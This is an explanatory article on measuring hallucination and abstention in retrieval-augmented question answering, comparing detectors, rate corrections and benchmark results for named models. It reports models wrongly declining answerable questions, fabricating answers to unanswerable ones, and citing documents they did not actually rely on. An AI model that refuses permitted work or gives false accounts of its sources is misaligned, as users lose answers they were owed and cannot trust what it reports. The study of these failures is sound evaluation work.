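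Sadat and colleagues also kept 240 cases in which ChatGPT had declined to answer. An expert found that the context contained the answer in 20 of them, so one in twelve of these abstentions was mistaken.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the collection of marked-up model outputs mentioned earlier, is larger, with 17,790 responses from six models of 2023. For about a third of the responses, the models were told to answer everyday questions using only three web passages. The other responses are news summaries and descriptions of businesses. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported spans in each response, and a third review followed when they differed considerably. The two agreed on whether there was anything to mark in 91.8% of responses, but agreed on only 78.8% of spans. A detector that scored much higher than this would probably be matching the habits of particular annotators.

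RAGTruth labels a true statement as a hallucination if the passages don't contain it, but adds an extra tag, so researchers who prefer the permissive definition can leave these cases out. Both collections remain in use. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a new detector and tests it on both.

### Matching words

The check that needs the least computation is to search the document for the answer's words. Suppose the library pamphlet says "The library closes at five on Saturdays" and lists the telephone number 555 1931. A resident asks about Saturday hours and the age of the building, and the model replies, "The library, built in 1931, closes at five on Saturdays." The pamphlet supports only the claim about closing time, although "1931" appears in it as part of the telephone number.

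Sadat and colleagues' word-overlap method compares each sentence of the answer with each sentence of the context in three steps:

1. Align the two sentences so that they share as many words as possible.
2. Add up the lengths of the shared phrases, ignoring short ones such as "in the".
3. Divide by the length of the shorter sentence, and treat the answer sentence as supported if the result is above a threshold.

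The shared phrase, "closes at five on Saturdays", makes up five of the seven words in the pamphlet's sentence, or 71%. The threshold that worked best on the development data was 10%, so the reply passes even though it includes an invented date.

They also tried a keyword check, in which ChatGPT listed the keywords in an answer and the method flagged the answer if more than 20% of them were missing from the context. The keywords in the library reply might be "library", "1931", "five" and "Saturdays". All four appear in the pamphlet, where "1931" is part of the telephone number, so this check would pass the reply too.

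On the DelucionQA test set, word overlap scored a macro-F1 of 71.1 and keyword matching scored 52.8. A third method, which turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, scored 69.5. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers. A program that labeled every answer non-hallucinated would score about 38.

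Matching is good at finding a name or number that appears nowhere in the document. It fails when the words are present but the relation between them is wrong. In one RAGTruth example, a passage about ultrasound scans gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy for good pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones. The response gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures, an error that matching misses because both numbers are in the passage. Matching also raises false alarms on paraphrases. For example, "shut on Mondays" shares no words with "open Tuesday to Saturday".

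### Entailment, for the whole answer or claim by claim

An entailment model takes two texts and scores whether the first implies the second. Developers train it on pairs in which people have labelled the second text as implied by the first, contradicted by it, or neither. To check an answer, a program typically breaks a long document into chunks, scores the answer against each chunk, and keeps the highest score. The program counts the answer as supported if that score is above a threshold.

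These models handle paraphrase much better than matching does, and most are small. AlignScore, a widely used one, took about half a second per short answer when Fadeeva and colleagues timed it. In their test on claims from a small Llama model's long answers, it ranked a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one 85.6% of the time.

But many scores fall in the middle. According to one passage in that test, most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days. The model's answer called this period the best time to harvest them, which the passage does not support. AlignScore gave the claim 0.61, so whether a checker flags it depends on the threshold. Chunking also causes errors. In the earlier town hall example, the two sentences that together date the library's opening are four pages apart and fall in different chunks. Neither chunk alone implies the date, so the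 checker wrongly flags it as unsupported.

A sound entailment model would reject the two-claim library reply because the pamphlet does not imply all of it. That verdict is correct, but the resident can't learn from it that the pamphlet supports the closing time. In claim checking, a language model first splits the answer into small, self-contained claims, here "The library was built in 1931" and "The library closes at five on Saturdays". The checker then scores each one.

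| Method | "Closes at five on Saturdays" | "Built in 1931" | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | no separate verdict | no separate verdict | supported |
| Keyword matching | no separate verdict | no separate verdict | supported |
| Entailment, whole reply | no separate verdict | no separate verdict | unsupported |
| Entailment, claim by claim | supported | unsupported | one claim of two supported |

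Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. If the claim about closing time loses the words "on Saturdays", the checker may compare it with the weekday hours. The instructions Fadeeva and colleagues gave GPT-4o for this task contain a mild example. They break up a sentence stating that photosynthesis converts sunlight, carbon dioxide and water into glucose and oxygen, and one resulting claim is that photosynthesis "converts sunlight into glucose". This differs slightly from the original sentence, so a strict checker could reject the claim even though the document supports the sentence.

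Whether splitting helps seems to depend on the checker. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested checkers with and without splitting on four collections of human-labelled summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of unsupported summaries a checker flags and the percentage of supported summaries it passes. A checker that flags every summary, or none, scores 50%.

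| Checker | Parameters | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 355 million | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o, best prompt for each | undisclosed | 77.4% | 73.0% |

The three small models did better when they checked claims separately, and the two larger ones did better when they checked the whole text at once. This is probably because small models handle long passages poorly, while large models can use the context around each claim. The texts being checked were summaries, so the pattern may not hold for short answers to questions.

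### Language models as judges

GPT-4o in that table serves as a *judge*, a general-purpose language model that is given the document and the answer and told to decide whether the document supports the answer. A judge needs no training, and its instructions can specify how to treat borderline cases, such as whether common knowledge counts as support. However, it requires a call to a large model for every answer.

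Early judges flagged too many supported answers. When Niu and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on RAGTruth's question-answering responses, it caught 90.6% of those with unsupported content, but only a third of the responses it flagged had any. Results had improved by 2026. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that a judge without special training was competitive with specially trained detectors, although all of them still made many errors. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 human-labelled samples with contexts of up to 94,000 characters.

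To help their judge, FaithJudge, assess a summary, Tamber and colleagues give it examples: other models' summaries of the same article, in which human annotators have marked the unsupported passages. They tested it on FaithBench, whose articles were chosen because earlier detectors disagreed about them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy reached 84.0%, while no method without examples had exceeded 68.8%. The gain was smaller on RAGTruth's question-answering responses, from 81.6% to 85.4%.

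The 84% excludes summaries that annotators had called benign or questionable. When Tamber and colleagues counted those as unsupported, the figure was 77.6%. FaithJudge also needs human annotations for each document it checks, so it works for repeatedly scoring new models on a fixed test, but not for a company whose customers upload new contracts every day.

The choice of judge can change the result considerably. Three models judged the same 511 responses from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash itself flagged 31 as unsupported (6%), o3-mini flagged 52 (10%), and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71 (14%). Gemini's low count is not clear evidence that it favours its own responses, because it also flagged fewer of the other models' responses than the other judges did.

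### Detectors that mark the unsupported words

A span detector marks the words in an answer that the document does not support. In the library reply, it would ideally mark only "built in 1931". Some span detectors label each word, and others are language models that quote the unsupported parts. Both kinds need training examples with the unsupported spans marked, which are expensive to collect by hand.

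In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) generated most of their examples automatically. They started from a correct answer and had a language model propose a small replacement, such as a wrong version number or an invented function name. A program then made the replacement, so they knew exactly which characters were wrong. This produced 74,285 examples, about half with errors, covering computer code, the output of programming tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. They added RAGTruth and a multilingual collection, then trained a model with 2 billion parameters as a detector.

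The main measure is span-F1, which combines the share of marked characters that are wrong with the share of wrong characters that the detector marked. The detector scored 0.689 overall, 0.866 on software documentation, 0.719 on tool output and 0.602 on code. On code, the best judge without special training scored only 0.22. Code is hard for general judges because a correct fix contains lines that are not in the existing program, and the judges often marked these lines as fabricated. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which gives only whole-answer verdicts, caught every faulty code answer, but its precision was 0.50 on a test where half the answers were faulty, so it must have flagged nearly all of them.

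The overall score probably overstates how well the detector works, because most of the errors are artificial. On RAGTruth, where the errors occurred naturally and people marked them, its span-F1 was 0.574. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found a much larger gap with whole-answer labels. A trained detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on a collection in which a model had been told to hallucinate, but only 66% to 69% on natural errors. Scores on artificial errors are therefore a weak basis for choosing a detector.

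Progress on natural errors has been fairly slow. Niu and colleagues' own fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 78.7 in 2024 for deciding whether a RAGTruth response contains any unsupported span. Another system reached 83.9 later that year. Kovács and colleagues' detector, which is much smaller than the other two and also covers code, reached 81.8 in 2026. Errors in RAGTruth's labels may account for part of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

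### Signals from inside the model

The methods so far work on finished text, but a developer who runs the answering model can also look at how it produced the answer. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word piece, and a low probability for "1931" suggests that the model guessed. Computing this takes almost no extra time. The developer can also ask the question several times and check whether the answers agree, which takes longer. Other methods use the model's internal activity directly. Lookback Lens (2024), for example, compares the model's attention to the supplied context with its attention to the text it has just written.

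A high probability for an answer, or agreement among a model's repeated answers, is weak evidence that the document supports it. These signals can catch an invented answer that changes between attempts, but a model that has firmly memorized "1931" gives the year a high probability and repeats it every time, even though the pamphlet does not contain it. In Fadeeva and colleagues' test, AlignScore's ranking was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the best of five uncertainty signals.

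Their own method, FRANQ, which Fadeeva and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026, estimates whether a claim is true, with support as an intermediate step:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

FRANQ takes the probability that a claim is supported from AlignScore. For long answers, it uses the model's confidence with the passages as the chance that a supported claim is true, and the model's confidence without them as the chance that an unsupported claim is true. Suppose "built in 1931" has a support score of 0.1, and the chance that it is true is 0.95 if supported and 0.70 if unsupported. FRANQ's estimate is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.70, or about 0.73. FRANQ would probably accept the date as true, although the pamphlet does not support it.

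Fadeeva and colleagues scored each method by how well it picked out false claims. On long answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, FRANQ scored 0.140, compared with 0.124 for the best alternative and about 0.06 for guessing. On short answers from the same model, FRANQ scored 0.631 and the best alternative scored 0.629. Most results for the other models also favoured FRANQ, but the improvements were generally modest. FRANQ added about 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds the model needed for a short answer.

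Many claims in the same data were true but unsupported. For that Llama model, 63% of the claims in long answers were unsupported, but 91% of all claims in those answers were true, so at least 85% of the unsupported claims must have been true. This is partly because the model was prompted to draw equal numbers of claims from the passages and from its own knowledge.

### Validating a checker and correcting its count

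All of these methods make mistakes, so the share of answers a checker flags can differ from the share that are unsupported. The difference depends on the checker's *sensitivity*, the share of unsupported answers it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of supported answers it passes. To measure both, a team has people label a sample of answers without seeing the checker's results, then compares their labels with those results.

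*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. The flagged answers are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

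Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of answers. The corrected rate of unsupported answers is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%, half the observed rate. For example, if 40 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, the judge flags 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 960 supported answers, or 48, so 48 of its 80 flags are false alarms.

When unsupported answers are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If the team estimated specificity at 95% from 200 supported answers, the true specificity could plausibly be between 91% and 97%. At 97% the corrected rate is 6.5%, and at 92% or below it is zero or negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends publishing the corrected rate with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the observed rate.

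The correction is also valid only if the checker makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled sample. By Tamber and colleagues' counts, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 FaithBench summaries with unwanted content and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones, a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. At that specificity, it would flag about 18 of 139 answers even if all of them were supported, but it flagged only one of 139 question-answering responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so putting the FaithBench error rates into the formula gives a negative estimate. FaithBench consists of unusually difficult articles, and error rates measured on it don't apply to easier material.

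Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several models can bias or even reverse a comparison. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 4%, but the second writes longer answers, and the judge's specificity is 92% on those and 95% on the first model's. The judge flags about 11% of the second model's answers. Correcting that figure with the first model's error rates gives nearly 8%, about twice the true rate. Labeling a sample of answers from each model avoids this by providing separate error rates.

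If the judge flags nothing, the formula has nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case in a system that carries out customers' transactions. The automatic judge flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. The paper also points out that the error rates and the count must use the same unit. A sensitivity measured on single claims cannot correct a count of whole answers, because the judge has five chances to flag an answer that contains five unsupported claims.

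A random sample may contain too few unsupported answers to measure sensitivity. If 4% of answers are unsupported, a sample of 200 would include only about eight. The team can instead have people label some of the flagged answers and some of the passed ones from the data it wants to measure. In the example above, 40% of the flagged answers and just under 1% of the passed ones would be unsupported. Weighting these rates by the shares of answers flagged (8%) and passed (92%) gives 4% again, without relying on error rates measured on other data. The sample of passed answers has to be large because each unsupported answer found there represents many others.

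All of this assumes the human labels are correct. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined disputed labels in two summarization datasets. When two language-model judges agreed with each other but not with the original label, human adjudicators sided with the judges in 15 of 21 cases in one dataset and 55 of 63 in the other. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors and could read the judges' explanations, which may have swayed them. Even so, it is worth having a second person review the cases where a judge and a human label disagree, ideally without knowing which verdict is the judge's.

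### Did the model use the document or remember the fact?

Even a perfect support check would not show whether the model got its answer from the document. Suppose the model answers that the library closes at five on Saturdays, and the pamphlet agrees. The model may have used the pamphlet, or it may have ignored it and used a time memorized from the library's website. The pamphlet supports the answer either way. But if the library changes its hours and prints a new pamphlet, a model that answers from memory will still give the old closing time.

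Even when a citation supports a statement, the model may not have relied on the cited document. A model can answer from prior belief and then attach a document that happens to agree, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their experiment, the model had not relied on the cited document for up to 57% of citations.

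The simplest test is to remove the document and ask the question again. Suppose a model answered "five" when asked for the closing time given in a pamphlet. If it can't give the time without the pamphlet, its first answer probably came from the pamphlet. The second prompt should ask for the model's best answer, since a model told to answer only from a document may abstain when there isn't one, even if it remembers the fact. If the model still replies "five", it could have answered from memory the first time, but it may also have known the time and still read it in the pamphlet. The second reply could also be a guess, since five is a common closing time.

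Altering the document is more informative. The tester changes the Saturday closing time from five o'clock to twenty to four throughout the pamphlet, including any table or map caption, and asks again. If the model now replies "twenty to four", its answer depends on the pamphlet, because neither memory nor guesswork would produce that time. If it still replies "five", it is overriding the pamphlet. The new time should be too unusual to guess but still believable, since a model might reasonably reject a closing time of three in the morning. One question shows little, so a tester would alter many facts and report the share of answers that change to match.

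A developer with access to the model's probabilities can run a version of the removal test without generating new answers. FRANQ does this by removing the passages and recalculating the probability of the original answer's words. If "five" goes from likely to unlikely, the passages affected the answer, while a word like "1931" that stays just as likely probably came from the model's memory.

Fadeeva and colleagues' results suggest that this works to some extent, though they used the measure to predict truth. When high confidence without the passages was counted as a sign of support, the measure ranked pairs of claims correctly only 27.3% of the time, far below chance. Counting high confidence as a sign that a claim is unsupported gives 72.7%, better than any of the ordinary uncertainty signals. The claims that the model still rated as likely without the passages tended to be the ones that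 the passages did not support. The result comes from one small model, under the prompt that told it to mix the passages with its own knowledge, and the effect could be weaker when a model is instructed to use only the document.

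## Calculating the rates, and what they are for recent models

Once every question and reply has a label, each rate is a simple fraction. The same replies give several different rates, and two reasonable ones can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Four rates and two models

- **Fabrication rate:** unanswerable questions to which the model gives a specific answer ÷ all unanswerable questions
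- **False abstention rate:** answerable questions the model declines ÷ all answerable questions
- **Accuracy on attempted questions:** correct answers ÷ answerable questions the model attempts
- **Coverage:** questions the model answers ÷ all questions

Joren and colleagues pair coverage with *selective accuracy*, the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers given. If every question in the test is answerable, this equals accuracy on attempted questions. In a mixed test, any fabricated answer makes it lower than that, because the answer counts as given but not as correct.

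Premise denials need to be counted separately because they are neither abstentions nor specific answers. When a model makes them, its fabrication rate and its *correct abstention rate* (the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains) add up to less than 100%.

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions, 200 of which are unanswerable, and neither model makes any premise denials. Each is right on 90% of the answerable questions it attempts. Model A answers 60 of the unanswerable questions and wrongly declines 40 of the answerable ones. Model B is more cautious. It answers 10 of the unanswerable questions and wrongly declines 200 of the answerable ones.

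| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | 30% (60 of 200) | 5% (10 of 200) |
| False abstention rate | 5% (40 of 800) | 25% (200 of 800) |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 90% (684 of 760) | 90% (540 of 600) |
| Coverage | 82.0% | 61.0% |
| Selective accuracy | 83.4% (684 of 820) | 88.5% (540 of 610) |
| Overall accuracy, counting correct abstentions | 82.4% | 73.0% |
| Average of correct abstention and attempt rates | 82.5% | 85.0% |
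| Balanced F1 | 84.4% | 83.3% |

Model A's overall accuracy is more than nine points higher than Model B's, mostly because four fifths of the questions are answerable and A attempts nearly all of them. If each model behaved as it did here on a test with more than 42% unanswerable questions, B would have the higher accuracy. Overall accuracy is therefore informative only if the test has about the same mix of questions as real users ask.

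One way to remove the effect of the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions is to average the correct abstention rate (70% for A, 95% for B) with the share of answerable questions attempted (95% for A, 75% for B), which puts B ahead. Thakur and colleagues instead use a balanced F1, which treats the two kinds of question as equally common and puts A ahead by about one point. Its recall is the share of answerable questions attempted, and its precision is the share of all attempts that fall on answerable questions. Neither score depends on whether the attempted answers are right.

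None of these combined scores accounts for how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. Model A gives 684 correct answers and 136 wrong ones, made up of 76 errors and 60 fabrications. Model B gives 540 correct answers and 70 wrong ones. The models tie when a wrong answer loses about 2.2 points, and A scores higher when the penalty is smaller. A tourist office might therefore choose A, while a hospital pharmacy, where mistakes are more harmful, should choose B. Scoring the two kinds of question separately lets readers choose a model based on the penalty that suits their use.

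### Small tests

Suppose the test had only 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable, and the models fabricated at the same rates, so that A answered six of the 20 and B answered one. The Wilson interval, which Thakur and colleagues use for their rates, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of unanswerable questions (not the size of the whole test), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Model A's true fabrication rate could be from 15% to 52%, and model B's from 1% to 24%. With 200 unanswerable questions and the same observed rates, the ranges shrink to 24–37% and 3–9%. A model that fabricated no answers to the 20 questions could still have a true rate as high as 16%.

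Because both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question and ignoring the questions on which they agree is more sensitive. If B's one fabrication is among A's six, the models differ on five questions, and A fabricates on all five. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 16, so even this comparison doesn't quite settle which is better.

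### Fabrication in long documents

The largest published measurement of fabrication uses RIKER, the method that writes documents from a database of invented facts. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 models of 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. All were open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Roig tested all 35 on documents totalling 32,000 tokens, which is very roughly 24,000 English words. Roig also tested 26 of them on 128,000 tokens and 11 on 200,000.

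Each model answered at four settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At zero, it always picks the most probable word. Roig ran each setting eight times. For some of the models, the table gives the lowest fabrication rate at any temperature and the share of questions about a single document that the model answered correctly at 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Facts found, 32K | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 128K | Fabrication, 200K |
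|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19% at 32,000 tokens. Seven of the 35 models stayed below 10% at that length, and the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. These rates are best cases, because Roig chose each model's temperature and hardware after seeing the results. A company that picked a temperature in advance would usually do a little worse.

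No model tested at 200,000 tokens kept its hallucination rate below 10%. This result is limited because only two of the seven models that stayed below 10% at 32,000 tokens were tested at the longer length. Qwen3 Next's rate was just over 10% at 200,000 tokens, while GLM 4.6's rose from 7% to nearly 70%. Roig excluded models that did not natively support a given length, so GLM 4.5's rate at 200,000 tokens is unknown.

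The fabrication rate rose with document length for most models, but not all. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 40% to 32% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, though the model also answered fewer questions correctly overall. GLM 4.6 did so much worse on longer documents that teams have good reason to test at the length they intend to use.

Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly at the temperature that gave its best overall accuracy, but its fabrication rate at that temperature was 53%. GLM 4.5 Air found facts about equally well and had a fabrication rate of 3% to 6%. Roig concludes that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are separate abilities, and that a benchmark with only answerable questions would make the Llama model look safe.

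However, every model in this test that was poor at finding facts was also poor at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Of the 35 models, 20 answered fewer than 90% of the single-document questions correctly at their best-accuracy settings, and each of those 20 fabricated answers to at least 22% of the unanswerable questions. Perhaps a model has to read the documents reliably before it can detect that something is missing from them.

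A model's size was a poor predictor of its fabrication rate. Within the Llama 3.1 series, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated answers to 40% of the unanswerable questions, the 70-billion-parameter model to 50%, and the 405-billion-parameter model to 27%. Roig argues that a model's family predicts its rate better than its size does, and cites the GLM models as consistently low. But the lowest rate for GLM 4.7, the newest of them, was 16%.

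The effect of temperature is mixed. Across 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware, temperature zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 and the lowest fabrication rate in 42. Four temperatures were tested, so if temperature made no difference, zero would have had the lowest fabrication rate in about a quarter of the combinations. It did in nearly half, which doesn't support Roig's conclusion that setting temperature to zero can increase hallucination for the majority of models.

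A better argument against temperature zero is that some models got stuck repeating themselves. At 128,000 tokens, 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at that setting ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 2% at temperature one. At 32,000 tokens, this rarely happened with most models.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Kamiwaza makes none of the tested models but has some interest in the problem looking serious. Nobody had independently replicated the results when Roig published them. The documents are templated, all in English, and full of similar leases and reports. This may make records easier to mix up than in a real archive, though a real archive's less regular wording may make questions harder to answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a closed commercial model.

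### Do documents make a model abstain more or less?

Two studies appear to disagree on whether models abstain more or less when given retrieved text. Joren and colleagues tested leading models of 2024 and found that they abstained less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% of questions without context to 52% with it, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, and so more likely to give a wrong answer when it should abstain.

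In October 2026, Thakur and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain more often on the questions they should decline. They tested 27 models on their Minecraft questions. Thirteen of the models can run with or without written reasoning, so there were 40 configurations in total. With a single search that returned five passages, the correct abstention rate rose significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations and fell significantly in none. The table gives the averages, with the share of specific answers calculated by subtraction.

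| | No retrieval | One search | Up to two further searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstains | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denies the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gives a specific answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempts an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the question sets. Joren and colleagues used three datasets in which every question has a known answer, and sorted the questions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer them. A model that can't answer from memory should abstain when it has no context. If it is then given context that contains the answer, it should answer, so fewer abstentions in this case are an improvement.

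The same thing happened in DeclineCraft. Models declined to answer 9.4% of its 700 answerable questions without retrieval and only 2.7% after one search. If Thakur and colleagues had used only those questions, they too would have reported that models abstain less when they have documents. The overall increase in abstention came entirely from the 300 unanswerable questions.

The worry in Joren and colleagues still has some basis, because the models they tested often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. Claude abstained more often than GPT-4o and Gemini, but also got fewer of those questions right. However, the overall abstention figures combine sufficient and insufficient context, so they can't show whether insufficient context by itself makes a model less likely to abstain.

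The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. The 2024 questions are mostly about public facts, where a partly relevant passage can help a model recall the answer or narrow down a guess. In DeclineCraft, a passage that lists the older kinds of horse armor makes it fairly obvious that copper is missing. The prompts may also have had an effect, since DeclineCraft's give the model a sentence to use when it lacks the answer. Without context, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained 100% of the time, even though it could surely have answered some of the questions, so it was probably responding to something in the instructions.

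### More searching, less abstention

In the repeated version of DeclineCraft, the model first judges whether the five passages are sufficient. If they aren't, it writes follow-up queries and receives more passages, up to two more times. Compared with a single search, this lowered the correct abstention rate significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and raised it significantly in none. Average accuracy on the answerable questions rose by 0.8 points. A typical configuration gave about six more correct answers out of 700 and about 30 fewer correct abstentions out of 300.

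One question was about the Sulfur Cube, a Minecraft creature that comes in twelve types. The game's developers added it after the documents' cut-off date. Without retrieval, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. After one search, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it found a page about an older creature, the Magma Cube. The model then claimed that this creature was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

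The extra text may explain part of the drop. Thakur and colleagues also ran 11 models with ten passages from a single search. The average correct abstention rate was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with repeated searching. Doubling the passages lowered the rate nearly half as much as repeated searching did. The rest of the drop might come from the follow-up queries, still more text, or asking the model whether its context is sufficient, but the experiment can't separate these.

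Better searching had a similar effect. Across 12 models, plain keyword search gave an average correct abstention rate of 59.4%. The standard method, which combines keywords with similarity of meaning, gave 54.7%. Adding a model to rewrite the queries and another to reorder the results lowered the average to 49.8%. All 12 models fell below their rate under the standard method, although few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant. Finding more closely related passages seems to give a model more material for a wrong answer, but it also slightly raised accuracy on the answerable questions.

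These rates all come from a prompt that lets models use their own knowledge. Thakur and colleagues also tried the context-only prompt on a sample of the questions, with one passage each. Under that prompt, nine configurations declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, so fabrication nearly disappeared. But they also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under the usual prompt.

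Thakur and colleagues treat this as a drawback, which it is for their purposes. But more than half of the answerable questions were given without the passage that contained the answer. A model that follows a context-only instruction should decline most of those, so an overall decline rate of around half would be about right for strict grounded question answering. The configurations at 33% were probably still answering some questions from what they learned in training, and those at 78% were declining some that the passage answered.

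### Differences between models

The rates vary widely around the averages. The table gives results for eight of the models, with written reasoning switched off where possible.

| Model | Correct abstention, no retrieval | Correct abstention, one search | Correct abstention, repeated search | Answerable questions attempted, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
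| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% | 66.0% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0% | 60.3% | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 36.0% | 19.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 99.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest correct abstention rate after one search, but it declined to answer more than a fifth of the answerable questions. For example, when asked which creature scares off cave spiders, it replied that the context did not contain the answer, although the first passage it received included it (armadillos). Gemma 4 31B looks like the better compromise, with a 95% interval of 79% to 87% for correct abstention. However, Thakur and colleagues used it as the verifier when they built the test, which could conceivably have favoured it.

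This table ranks Qwen3 Next and Llama 3.3 70B in the opposite order from RIKER, so a team choosing between them would pick a different model depending on which test it used. Qwen3 Next was among the best models in RIKER, fabricating answers to 7% of the unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens, but it has the lowest correct abstention rate in DeclineCraft. Llama 3.3 70B fabricated answers to 42% in RIKER, but its correct abstention rate in DeclineCraft is well above average.

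Part of the explanation may be that Qwen3-Next often denies the premise. That counts against it in DeclineCraft, where the item exists. In RIKER, many of the unanswerable questions ask about a person who appears nowhere in the documents, and a reply that there is no such person might be accepted as equivalent to "Unknown". The two tests also use very different amounts of text, and DeclineCraft's five passages contain at most 1,500 characters each. Whatever the reason, it is risky to assume that a model's fabrication rate on one test will hold for another kind of document.

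### Size, release date and thinking

Larger models were more accurate in DeclineCraft but not detectably better at abstaining. Among the 20 open-weight models, total parameters had a rank correlation of +0.60 with accuracy and −0.24 with correct abstention, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no consistent relationship. Chance alone could easily produce the −0.24. Twenty models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between size and abstention in either direction, but a strong tendency for larger models to abstain better would probably have shown up.

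Newer models were no better either under the strict scoring. The correlation between release month and correct abstention was −0.16 across the 27 models, again consistent with no relationship. If premise denials such as "copper horse armor is not a recognized item" count as abstentions, the correlation becomes +0.47 and is statistically significant. Thakur and colleagues point out that this fits with newer families denying premises more often.

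The measured effect of *thinking*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, also depends on whether premise denials count as abstentions. Without retrieval, switching thinking on lowered the correct abstention rate significantly for 8 of the 13 models that allow it and raised it for none. The average drop was 14 points. Many of the lost abstentions became premise denials, with 372 replies changing from abstention to denial and only 51 changing the other way. If denials count as abstentions, the rate instead rises by about two points on average.

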